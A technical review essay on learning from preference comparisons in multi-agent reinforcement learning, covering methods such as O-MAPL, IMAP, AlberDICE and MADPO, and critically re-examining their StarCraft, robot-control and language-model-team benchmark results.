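The second step requires the probability of the teammates' recorded actions given the agent's own action. AlberDICE estimates this with a network that predicts the agents' actions one at a time, each based on the previous ones, so it doesn't assume that the recorded agents acted independently.

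In the matching game with uniform recordings, suppose the penalty strength is 0.1 and the second robot happens to choose A 51% of the time. The first robot's best reply is to choose B 55% of the time. The second then chooses A 73% of the time, and the first chooses B 99% of the time, by which point the robots have settled on (B, A).

Every agent optimises the same objective, so each update improves the team's score or leaves it unchanged. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium, but in the example it does better than this guarantees. If both robots start at exactly 50/50, neither gains by changing alone, so 50/50 is also an equilibrium. The procedure leaves this equilibrium only because real networks never start perfectly balanced.

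Alternating updates, like MAGPIE's idealised procedure, can settle on a poor convention. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if they choose differently. In the recordings, each agent chooses A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With such a partner, choosing A earns 0 on average, B earns −17 and C earns −16. An agent that updates alone therefore moves further towards A, and the team ends up with 5 instead of 20.

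Their method, InSPO, also updates the agents in turn, but it adds a reward for randomness so that the agents don't give up rare actions too early. If the partner chose all three actions equally often, C would be the best reply, with an average reward of −6.7, compared with −10 for B and −11.7 for A. InSPO also trains each policy only on recorded actions, whereas AlberDICE uses actions drawn from the policy being trained, which may produce unrecorded combinations. Liu and colleagues prove that InSPO converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents favour better actions but sometimes choose others, but this doesn't guarantee the best joint policy either.

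Methods that solve small coordination games don't always do well on larger tasks. Matsunaga and colleagues report that AlberDICE clearly outperformed its baselines on several standard tests, including SMAC. But when Bui and colleagues tested it on 15 SMACv2 tasks with known rewards, its win rates averaged 8.6%, compared with 22.1% for plain imitation and 27.0% for ComaDICE, which uses weighted cloning. They ran the baselines with default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. These battles may also contain few arbitrary choices of role, so that AlberDICE's other weaknesses matter more.

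AlberDICE and InSPO both need rewards, which O-MAPL could supply. Its Q and V don't depend on the agents' policies, so a researcher could calculate the implied reward for every recorded step, then train the policies on those rewards with AlberDICE or InSPO instead of cloning. This would lose some of the simplicity of a one-phase method, but each agent would learn to act with the others' current policies.

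### Following the gradient during play

IMAP, the online version of O-MAPL, doesn't rely on old recordings, because the agents keep playing with their current partners. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves another kind of consistency for it. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters to raise the expected return fastest. The paper states that the joint policy gradient is a weighted sum of the agents' local ones:

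∇J(π) = w₁∇J(π₁) + … + wₙ∇J(πₙ),

where the local gradients use the agents' local advantages and the weights come from the mixing network. The proof relies on these conditions:

- The joint policy is a product, so its log is a sum, as in the cloning theorem.
- Q and V share one linear mixing, with weights that don't vary with the situation or the actions.
- The data come from the current policies, which makes the mixing constant average out.
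- An agent's local advantage doesn't depend on what its teammates do.

The paper doesn't state the last condition, but its proof uses it to drop the terms that combine one agent's policy with another's advantage. The condition fails because each local advantage contains the change in the critic's forecast, which depends on every agent's actions. The proof also starts from the formula that counts this change once per agent.

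These two errors cancel when the advantages cover only one step. An agent's local advantage, multiplied by its weight, differs from the global one only in terms that the agent's action at that step doesn't affect, such as its partners' rewards, and these terms average out of the agent's gradient. The result therefore holds for one-step advantages despite the flawed proof. IMAP's actual advantages include later steps, so the equation is only approximate for them.

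IMAP also omits the weights when it updates the policies. In plain gradient ascent, the policies of agents with small weights would then change faster than they would under the joint gradient, though still in a direction that improves the team's return.

Following the joint gradient helps in the matching game. At exactly 50/50 the gradient is zero, but if the second robot chooses A 51% of the time, the first succeeds more often with B, and the gradient moves its policy towards B. Online learning with the true payoffs would therefore drift towards one of the two good pairs. IMAP has no such gradient to follow in a one-step version of the game. Its implied team reward is a weighted sum of separate rewards for the two robots, and when all four joint actions are equally common in the comparisons, the best-fitting sum is the same for all four. In a longer task, the robots' next observations may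 reveal a clash, and the implied rewards can then reflect it.

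## What do the benchmark experiments show?

A game as small as XOR can show how a method fails, but not how often this matters in larger tasks. Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 22 larger tasks: three MAMuJoCo robots, four SMAC maps and 15 SMACv2 battles. They drew 1,000 pairs of recorded runs for each robot and 2,000 for each StarCraft task, from teams of three quality levels. A label covers a whole run, which can last 1,000 steps for a robot. There were four baselines:

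- Cloning imitates the preferred run in each pair and ignores the other.
- Independent learners each apply Hejna and Sadigh's single-agent method without combining their values.
- The two-phase method fits a reward model and then trains the policies with OMIGA.
- The plain sum works like O-MAPL but simply adds up the agents' values.

Bui and colleagues trained each method four times from different random starting points. For StarCraft, they ran every test with two sets of labels, one from a rule and one from the language model GPT-4o. These are the average win rates over the 19 StarCraft tasks:

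| Method | Separate reward model | How the agents' values combine | Rule labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | no | no values | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Independent learners | no | not combined | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Two-phase | yes | learned weights | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Plain sum | no | weights of 1 | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | no | learned weights | 35.1% | 38.5% |

With rule labels, O-MAPL had the highest win rate on 16 of the 19 tasks and tied for the highest on another. The version Bui and colleagues published at the ICML conference in July 2025 has the same win rates as the January preprint.

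### Where the gain comes from

O-MAPL and the two-phase method both use learned linear mixing, so the gap between them is the best available estimate of the benefit of dropping the reward model. That gap is 10.7 points with rule labels and 9.0 with GPT-4o labels. The gap between O-MAPL and the plain sum, which measures the value of the learned weights and constant, is only 2.6 points with rule labels and 2.9 with GPT-4o labels. On 13 of the 19 tasks, the plain sum scored at least as well as O-MAPL or within 3 points of it.

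The independent learners also have no reward model, but they did worse than plain cloning, so dropping the reward model isn't enough by itself. Summing the agents' values, without learned weights, raised the average by 9.7 points with rule labels. This makes sense because an independent learner has to fit preference labels for the whole team using only its own actions.

The two-phase baseline might also have performed better with more tuning. Bui and colleagues report one set of training settings for all experiments, although OMIGA is sensitive to the strength of its penalty and to the scale of the learned reward. Their list of settings omits the temperature β, which controls how far O-MAPL's policies depart from the recordings. For single agents, Hejna and Sadigh found that a carefully tuned reward network did at least as well as their one-phase method.

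The largest gap is on the SMAC map corridor, where the two-phase method won 49.0% of battles and O-MAPL won 93.2%. SMAC's creators rate this map as super hard, but these recordings make it easy. Cloning alone won 89.3%, and the plain sum won 93.9%, slightly more than O-MAPL. The two-phase method therefore did far worse than simply cloning the recordings. Bui and colleagues suggest that a separate reward phase works less well when a task needs strong coordination. The undetermined constant in the reward is another possible cause, because corridor has the longest recorded battles of all the StarCraft tasks (up to 394 steps), and a small error at every step adds up. No experiment separates these explanations. Without corridor, the average gap between the two-phase method and O-MAPL falls from 10.7 points to 8.8.

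Team size reveals a clearer pattern. These are the average win rates on SMACv2 with rule labels:

| Agents in the team | Cloning | Two-phase | Plain sum | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.7% | 38.7% | 40.6% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 21.8% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| 20 | 17.5% | 12.4% | 23.7% | 26.2% |

The two-phase method is 9 points better than cloning with five agents and 5 points worse with 20. We would expect this if policy training exploits errors in the reward model, because that problem grows with team size. With GPT-4o's labels the trend is weaker but in the same direction, from 5 points better to 2 points worse. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for the one-phase method, although Bui and colleagues don't discuss it.

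### How reliable are the differences?

The published standard deviations are large, but they seem to reflect chance in groups of four battles, perhaps one from each training run, and reveal little about how much the training runs differ. If a team wins each battle with probability p, chance alone gives its win rate over four battles a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/4). Two-phase training on the map with two walkers and 64 attackers has a win rate of 63.5%, for which the formula gives 24.1 points. The published figure is 24.0. For cloning on corridor, the formula gives 15.5 points, which matches the published figure.

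The win rates are more reliable than this suggests. They fit multiples of 1/512, so each is probably an average over 512 battles. With that many battles, luck could easily produce a 3-point difference between two methods on one map, but it would typically change the difference between their averages over 19 maps by only about 0.6 points. The 2.6-point benefit of learned mixing is therefore probably real, though four training runs are few, and a different choice of settings could have a larger effect.

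Bui and colleagues also list the average return of the recorded runs in each dataset. With rule labels, O-MAPL's return is below that average on 13 of the 22 tasks. In the five-against-five Terran battles, the recorded runs average 16.2 points out of 20, compared with 12.8 for O-MAPL and 10.2 for cloning. The recorded runs include expert teams, which raise the average, but also the poor teams that the labels are meant to steer the learner away from. The paper has no baseline trained on the true reward, so we can't tell whether the comparisons or the offline training caused the shortfall.

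### Robots and smaller datasets

On the MAMuJoCo robots, O-MAPL achieved the highest return on all three tasks. Its lead over the next-best method was 25% on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but only about 2% on the four-legged Ant and on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviations exceed the lead. On Hopper, the two-phase method beat the plain sum.

The ICML version also reports what happens when the researchers keep only part of the data:

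| Robot | Pairs | Plain sum | Two-phase | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 349 | 617 | 629 |
| Hopper | 500 | 604 | 702 | 735 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 847 | 890 | 1,114 |
| Ant | 250 | 896 | 953 | 1,189 |
| Ant | 500 | 1,142 | 1,175 | 1,283 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 1,376 | 1,334 | 1,406 |

Bui and colleagues imply that one-phase learning needs fewer comparisons. If so, its lead should be largest when data are scarce. This is true on Ant, where O-MAPL leads the two-phase method by 25% with 250 pairs and by 5% with 1,000. On Hopper, however, the lead grows from 2% with 250 pairs to 25% with 1,000. The test also removes recordings along with their labels, so it doesn't measure performance when recordings are plentiful and only labels are scarce, which is the usual situation when people do the judging.

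### Learning during play

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests IMAP, the online variant, on nine SMACv2 tasks and four MAMuJoCo robots, with five training runs each. The table gives average win rates:

| Method | Protoss, three tasks | Terran, three tasks | Zerg, two tasks with ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the final reward | 0.0% | 18.4% | 7.5% |
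| Online version of O-MAPL, with cloned policies | 10.6% | 22.2% | 9.6% |
| Separately fitted step rewards, then PPO | 21.4% | 27.0% | 14.9% |
| IMAP, labels from final rewards | 33.6% | 34.9% | 22.5% |
| IMAP, labels from Qwen-4B | 37.1% | 40.0% | 24.1% |

O-MAPL's offline advantage over the two-phase method disappears online. Its online version refines the same kind of value functions but trains its policies by cloning the team's own play, and it did worse than fitting a reward and running PPO. Cloning keeps a team close to the behaviour in its data, which helps when the data contain expert play but much less when they come from a team that is still losing. IMAP, which uses PPO instead of cloning, outperformed both methods.

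IMAP also did best on all four robots. Compared with separately fitted rewards and PPO, its return was 22% higher on Hopper, 55% higher on HalfCheetah and 14% higher on a swimming robot. On Reacher, a robot arm whose returns are negative, it scored −182 against −358.

The paper's ablation suggests that giving each agent separate credit has a small effect, although the paper calls it "crucial". With ten agents on each side, replacing the local advantages with one shared advantage lowered the win rate from 33.6% to 31.7% for Protoss, from 38.2% to 36.2% for Terran and from 27.8% to 26.2% for Zerg. In the same battles, IMAP's win rate was 7 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the method with separately fitted rewards. Most of this lead must therefore come from the implied team reward and the way IMAP learns it. In the offline experiments, learned mixing also accounted for only a small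 part of the gain.

Labels from Qwen-4B raised the win rate on eight of the nine tasks, and in another test stronger language models led to better teams. But the model reads summaries that include details such as the units' health, which the final reward doesn't reveal. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this extra information rather than better judgement. A fair test would give the baselines the same summaries.

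### What the labels measure

Bui and colleagues label the run from the higher-quality dataset as preferred, so the label depends only on which team produced each run. If an expert team wins 60% of its battles and a medium team wins 40%, the expert team loses and the medium team wins in 16% of random pairs. In those pairs, the rule labels the defeat as preferred. The label correctly identifies the better team, but a person watching the two battles would usually choose the win.

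GPT-4o produced the other set of labels by comparing text summaries of two battles. The published sample prompt lists each unit's health at the end, the number of deaths on each side and the number of steps. It doesn't describe the agents' actions, even though GPT-4o is supposed to assess how those actions contributed to victory. The prompt also includes criteria for choosing between the battles, above all healthy allies and damaged enemies. The paper mentions positions and weapon cooldowns as inputs too, but they don't appear in the sample.

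These labels come close to the score that the researchers hide from the learner, since SMAC's usual reward also counts damage, kills and victory, so it is not very surprising that they worked better than the rule. O-MAPL's win rate rose on 18 of 19 tasks, by 3.4 points on average. Cloning gained more, 4.1 points, just from imitating a better selection of runs. Bui and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o agreed with the true returns, although the simulator could have supplied them. GPT-4o's 38,000 labels cost $42.53, or about a tenth of a cent each. A person who needed ten seconds per pair would have worked for more than 100 hours.

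MAMuJoCo has only rule-based labels because its states are lists of joint positions and speeds, which the researchers couldn't turn into a useful prompt. Judging a robot's gait would require video or a person.

The implied rewards suggest that O-MAPL treats its judges as almost infallible. On every StarCraft task, the average total implied reward is at least 7.4 higher for preferred runs than for rejected runs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 7.4 means a preference probability above 0.999. Bui and colleagues see the gap as a sign that learning succeeded, but a model that had memorised its training labels would produce the same gap, and they don't report measuring it on new pairs.

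These totals also don't fit the published formula. The term φ pulls the reward at each step towards 1, so runs of 20 or 30 steps on either side of the comparison should have clearly positive totals. Instead, the totals are almost symmetric around zero, for example −4.5 and 4.8 for five marines against six. The code may use a different penalty, or the researchers may have centred the rewards before publishing them.

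### Studies with people

Bui and colleagues found no dataset of human comparisons for teams, and there still seems to be no public one.

The closest study with real people collects advice rather than comparisons. In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to prepare salads in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Training paused at most five times for a person to watch videos of the team and write comments in ordinary language. GPT-4o then assigned each comment to an agent and picked a suitable reward template. For example, a comment that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion became a penalty proportional to the chef's distance from the onion.

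In one of the harder kitchens, the team's return after 400 rounds of training was 164.8 with advice and 19.2 with the same learning algorithm but no advice. When people gave feedback only once, at the start, the average return fell by more than half. A few sentences of feedback can evidently help a lot when they identify the agent and its mistake, which a comparison of whole teams cannot do.

But unlike O-MAPL, M3HF has some protection against bad advice. It checks whether each new piece of advice improved the team's score on the original reward, and reduces the advice's weight if it didn't. Turning off these adjustments lowered the average return from 102.7 to 68.7. A team that learns only from comparisons can't make this check, because it has no independent score with which to detect the judge's mistakes.

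The test of bad advice was also mild. Wang and colleagues simulated such advice, and their example is a comment that the agents had completed the task and there was "Nothing to improve". Agents given this kind of advice did slightly worse than agents given none. The comment is useless, but it is less misleading than confident advice to the wrong chef would be. The researchers also had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, watch the videos in place of a person. Its suggestions were vague, such as "improve coordination", and helped little.

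### What artificial labels cannot test

A rule that always prefers the better dataset doesn't reproduce people's systematic mistakes, such as judging a run mainly by its last few seconds. The guarantees that Nika and colleagues prove for corrupted data depend on the share of bad data, and nobody knows that share for people who judge teams. The guarantees also assume that the remaining labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which only human data can test.

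Judges can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60% of owners prefer a fast run with one scratch, 40% prefer a slow, clean one, and all of them feel strongly. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled labels gives the fast run a reward only 0.41 higher. It would give the same result for a single owner who hardly cares and picks the fast run 60% of the time. This problem doesn't arise in these experiments because a rule or a single prompt has only one standard.

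The experiments also leave out the effort of judging a large team. GPT-4o's prompts averaged about 730 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Protoss battles with five units on each side and about 1,030 for battles with 20 on each side. The prompts grew by only about 40% while the number of units quadrupled, and they already included the total deaths and health, so the judge's task hardly changed with team size. A person watching the larger battle would have to follow 40 units at once, many of them hidden in the crowd, and their labels could easily be worse for 20 agents than for five.

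## Does the method carry over to teams of language models?

Like StarCraft agents, language models can work as a team, for example when one writes a helper function and another writes the main program that calls it. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, a September 2026 paper by four researchers at Northeastern University, tests whether comparisons can train such teams. Their two-phase method won more often than their one-phase method, the opposite of what Bui and colleagues found in their offline experiments.

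The task is still a Dec-POMDP. Each agent's observation is its prompt, and its action is its entire response. A program merges the responses into one solution, and the whole team receives a single reward for it.

### Why mixing networks drop out

Agents trained with QMIX choose the action with the highest local value, so they need a value for every action. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 256 tokens per response has about 10¹²⁸⁰ possible responses, which "cannot be enumerated, only sampled" (*The Trace Is the State*, 2026). The Northeastern researchers conclude that value-based methods, including those with mixing networks, are impractical for language models.

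The size of the action space is a weaker argument against O-MAPL, because O-MAPL never lists the joint actions and already works with continuous motor commands. In principle, a value network could score a whole response. But the Northeastern researchers, who didn't test O-MAPL, expect errors in a learned reward to spread to any values fitted to it.

The probability of a given response, by contrast, is easy to calculate because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which the model computes in one pass. Both new methods use these probabilities and no value functions.

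### Two phases: a reward model and a group average

The first phase fits a reward model R to joint histories, which contain every agent's prompts and responses. For a preferred history w and a rejected one l, the loss is the usual one:

−log σ(Σ R(hʷ, aʷ) − Σ R(hˡ, aˡ)),

where the sums run over the turns.

The second phase uses MAGRPO, an algorithm that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed for known rewards. The team solves the same task G times, here four, and the algorithm compares each solution's predicted reward with the group's average. This difference is the advantage A. The loss is

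−(1/G) Σ [G/(G − 1) · A − η log(π(h)/π_ref(h))] · log π(h),

where π(h) is the probability of all the team's responses in a history, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, and η sets the penalty for departing from it. Training treats the square bracket as a fixed weight.

Suppose two agents together write four travel plans with predicted rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average reward of 2 gives advantages of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Multiplying by 4/3 corrects for including each plan's own reward in the average, and gives 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. If we ignore the penalty, both agents become more likely to repeat their parts of the first plan and less likely to repeat their parts of the last.

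Subtracting the average also removes the constant that comparisons can't determine, as long as all four solutions take the same number of turns. But the method doesn't divide credit between the agents. If the hotel was excellent and the restaurants were in the wrong city, both agents get the same advantage.

### One phase: direct preference optimisation for a team

The one-phase method, multi-agent direct preference optimisation (MADPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the policies to explain the labels:

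−log σ(η log(π(hʷ)/π_ref(hʷ)) − η log(π(hˡ)/π_ref(hˡ))).

The implied reward of a history is η log(π/π_ref), so a response has a high reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy.

When agents act separately, their joint policy is the product of their individual policies, so this log is a sum with one term per agent. MADPO's implied reward therefore has the same form as the plain sum in VDN, and the same limits, even though MADPO has no mixing network. In the XOR game, MADPO would learn nothing from fixed comparisons that cover all four combinations equally. The two-phase method's reward model takes both actions as input together, so it can represent the game. Fresh comparisons would help MADPO once one robot favoured one of its actions.

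MADPO's derivation avoids this problem by assuming that the policies can produce any distribution over whole histories. A single model that writes the joint solution comes closer to satisfying this assumption than separate agents do, but even it can't control how the environment responds.

The agents also share one learning signal. At the start of training, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. Suppose the first agent then learns to separate its two responses by 10 units of log-probability, while the second learns nothing. With η = 0.1, the probability of the label rises to 0.73 and the updates for both agents shrink by almost half, so the first agent's progress slows the second agent's training.

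### Where the comparisons come from

In each round, the agents solve 20 tasks and a second policy, called the comparator, solves the same ones. A program, not the comparator, scores both solutions to each task with a hand-written reward function and labels the higher-scoring one as better. Training uses only the four pairs whose better solutions scored highest.

A decentralised policy has separate agents that each see only their own prompts and responses. A centralised policy sees everything and can write the joint solution itself. The researchers tested three pairings:

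- **Dec-Dec:** decentralised agents with a decentralised comparator.
- **Cen-Cen:** centralised agents with a centralised comparator.
- **Dec-Cen:** decentralised agents with a centralised comparator.

All four tasks use two small models when the agents are decentralised:

| Task | First agent writes | Second agent writes | Size of each model | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | a short summary | a detailed summary | 1.7 billion parameters | 250 |
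| Coding | a helper function | the main function | 3 billion | 16 |
| Tool use | any function calls it chooses | any function calls it chooses | 4 billion | 40 |
| Travel planning | route, transport and hotels | meals and sights | 4 billion | 22 |

Centralised policies use one model of roughly the pair's combined size.

### The results

These are percentages averaged over five training runs. The travel score is the share of plans without common-sense errors, such as including a restaurant in a city the traveller has already left.

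| Training | Summaries | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, decentralised | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| MAGRPO on the true reward, decentralised | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| Two-phase, Dec-Dec | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| One-phase, Dec-Dec | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Two-phase, Cen-Cen | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| One-phase, Cen-Cen | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
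| Two-phase, Dec-Cen | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
| One-phase, Dec-Cen | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

The two-phase method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but with centralised agents each method did better on two tasks. Small gaps mean little with only 16 coding problems and 22 trips. The gap on travel with Dec-Dec is much larger, at more than six of the 22 trips, and the one-phase method left that team performing far worse than before training.

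The researchers write that learning from comparisons approaches the performance of learning from the true reward. This holds for summaries and travel if we take the best of the six versions for each task, though the best version for travel is centralised. On tool use, the better method with decentralised agents and comparators reaches 22.7%, about half the 43.8% achieved by learning from the true reward. A single untrained model of about the pair's combined size gets 47.5%, although it makes more than twice as many calls as each agent in the pair.

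Adding a third agent had mixed effects. On travel, the two-phase method's score rose slightly, from 70.5% to 72.6%. On tool use, it fell from 22.7% to 18.4%, barely above the 17.5% that three untrained agents scored. The researchers suggest that longer joint histories make the reward harder to learn from the same number of comparisons, and that credit becomes harder to assign.

No people took part in these experiments. The reward functions that produced the labels are elaborate, and the one for travel combines more than ten weighted terms, so the experiments don't show that using comparisons saves the work of designing a reward. The same functions decided which four of the 20 pairs to keep. A judge who only compares two solutions to the same task couldn't tell which of the 20 winners is best.

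Another flaw in the summary score is that it compares the two summaries' lengths and vocabularies and counts transition words without checking either summary against the Reddit post. Two well-proportioned summaries of the wrong post could therefore get full marks. Summarising is the only task on which the one-phase method won with Dec-Dec, and it mostly tests whether the agents learned a format.

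### Fresh comparisons and stronger rivals

The researchers varied the Dec-Dec set-up in several ways. Each cell gives the two-phase result first and the one-phase result second:

| Change | Summaries | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 / 92.9 | 61.0 / 58.8 | 22.7 / 15.6 | 70.5 / 41.5 |
| Fixed comparisons | 70.9 / 87.1 | 46.4 / 23.0 | 7.5 / 3.1 | 63.6 / 46.8 |
| Fresh comparisons, old ones kept at full weight | 76.0 / 88.7 | 59.7 / 58.5 | 14.8 / 15.3 | 69.8 / 43.2 |
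| Comparator twice the agents' size | 66.9 / 61.3 | 48.8 / 49.2 | 18.8 / 3.8 | 56.4 / 43.2 |
| Comparator four times the agents' size | 66.5 / 71.8 | 50.0 / 49.8 | 22.9 / 21.9 | 65.6 / 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro as comparator | 70.1 / 74.6 | 63.5 / 65.7 | 21.8 / 22.7 | 71.2 / 47.4 |

For the fixed comparisons, the researchers collected 80 pairs before training and kept the best 16. For the fresh ones, they collected 20 pairs in each of four rounds and kept the best four each time. The totals were the same, but fresh comparisons did better except with the one-phase method on travel. On coding, fixed comparisons did worse because training got stuck with one agent doing all the work and the other idle, the "lazy agent" problem that Sunehag and colleagues described in 2017. Adding more pairs didn't help because the untrained models rarely cooperated, so their solutions contained few good examples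 of cooperation.

The standard set-up also gives older pairs less weight. After each round, a pair's weight shrinks to 80% of its previous value in the two-phase method and to 20% in the one-phase method. The researchers think that a reward model needs varied examples, good and bad, while MADPO needs mainly good ones. They tuned these two percentages, and that tuning may account for part of the improvement over equal weights.

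Using a stronger rival model doesn't reliably improve training. Doubling the rival's size lowered seven of the eight results. The researchers think this is because small agents can't reproduce what a larger model does. The labels may also carry less information, since when a stronger rival wins nearly every comparison, the reward model mostly learns to recognise who wrote a solution. Even so, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the rival, the one-phase method, MADPO, improved on every task except summaries and overtook the two-phase method on coding and tool use. MADPO directly raises the probability of the rival's good solutions, whereas in the two-phase method the rival affects only the reward model.

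The comparator's size also complicates the results for Dec-Cen. The researchers attribute the drop to the centralised comparator producing solutions that separate agents can't coordinate on, but this comparator is also about twice the size of each agent. Compared with a decentralised comparator of twice the agents' size, the centralised one did worse in five of eight cases and better in three. The harm from centralisation is clear for both methods only in coding, with drops from 48.8% to 20.3% and from 49.2% to 16.5%. In that task, the agent writing the main function has to call a helper it can't see, so a centralised solution may depend on details that a separate agent could only guess.

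### What happens with a critic

A critic, which forecasts the return, can replace the group average in the second phase. This works well with the true reward. In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents with a central critic settled after about 2,000 training steps, compared with about 5,000 for MAGRPO. In the newer comparison, the central critic also outperformed MAGRPO on all four tasks.

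On the learned reward, the ranking reverses:

| Second phase | Summaries | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic, true reward | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |
| Group average, learned reward | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Central critic, learned reward | 23.9 | 46.5 | 7.2 | 37.5 |
| Separate critics, learned reward | 26.7 | 38.9 | 4.6 | 14.6 |

With a central critic, three of the four results are below those of the untrained pair. The critic learns from an inaccurate reward that changes every round, and it adds its own errors. The group average also uses the learned reward, but it doesn't need a second network that could add more errors.

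Critics can work with learned rewards. IMAP trains one on its implied rewards and did better in StarCraft than every method it was compared with. It generates many battles to learn from, whereas these language models had 16 retained pairs in all of training.

### Is one phase more stable?

Bui and colleagues argue that separate reward and policy phases make training unstable. Among the language models, however, the one-phase method collapsed midway through training on travel, while the two-phase method collapsed when it used a critic, so the number of phases evidently does not determine stability.

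The methods also differ in how they train policies. O-MAPL learns values that take later steps into account and then clones recorded actions, while MADPO changes the policies directly without learning values. A failure of MADPO is therefore weak evidence against O-MAPL. Similarly, the success of a second phase without a critic doesn't show that OMIGA works, because OMIGA needs value functions.

The largest difference between the settings is probably that language models can write new solutions during training. The reward model scores these without further labels, so the second phase can learn from far more behaviour than the judge has seen, while MADPO learns only from the labelled pairs. In the offline StarCraft experiments, neither method could generate new behaviour. Two other results fit this explanation. In the test with fixed comparisons, the two-phase method could still write new solutions,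 and it won three of the four tasks. In the online StarCraft experiments, a separately fitted reward with PPO beat the online version of O-MAPL.

Two other differences may matter. The reward model uses the same kind of pretrained language model as the agents, so it presumably encodes a good deal about code and travel before it is trained on any labels, whereas Bui and colleagues train their reward network from scratch. Also, a StarCraft battle can last hundreds of steps, while these teams finish in a few turns at most, so estimating the value of later steps adds little.

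The limits of a sum could also hurt MADPO on travel, where the restaurants have to match the route. Its travel result rises from 41.5% to 73.6% with centralised agents and a centralised comparator, while the two-phase method gains only 6 points. But single-agent direct preference optimisation also made a model worse at travel, from 71.3% to 59.8%, and at coding, from 56.3% to 44.2%. A single agent has no teammate to coordinate with, so at least part of the problem comes from the method itself or its settings.

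For single models, either method can do better in theory, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this, and also constructs a case where the true reward depends on only a few features and the two-phase method needs far fewer samples.

### Other language-model teams trained on preferences

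There is still little work on preference learning for teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the rewards in 84 selected works into eight families, none of which is rewards learned from comparisons. The related systems from 2026 mostly answer questions whose answers a program can check, so no judge is needed.

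*AMATA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides question answering into six roles, such as finding documents, filtering them and verifying the answer. One model learns all six, so the roles don't have separate policies. Training ranks whole runs, and a run that reaches the right answer can still be ranked lower if its roles don't fit together as the designers expect (for example, finding documents should go with filtering them). The researchers report an average improvement of about 4% over strong baselines, with about 70% fewer tokens. The preferences partly reflect the designers' view of how a team should work, and this helps only if that view is right.

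A label on a whole run gives every step the same signal, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out for a single planning model. In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by comparing one agent's messages at a time. In each of their three teams, one agent answers and a reviewer comments. To judge a comment, they let the answering agent revise its answer ten times and count the correct revisions. If one comment leads to eight correct answers and another to two, the reviewer learns to prefer the first. They discard pairs that differ by fewer than six correct answers. They then train the reviewer with direct preference optimisation, followed by the answering agent in a similar way.

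This is a practical solution to the credit problem because the comparison concerns one message, and the score measures that message's contribution to the team. But the method requires known answers and many extra runs, which the owner of two robots wouldn't have.

The three teams vote on the final answer and average 76.3% across five models and five question sets. A single pair trained the same way gets 74.5% and an untrained pair 73.5%, so preference training adds about one point. The rest of the gain comes from the vote, since the three teams score between 74.1% and 74.7% on their own, no better on average than the single pair.
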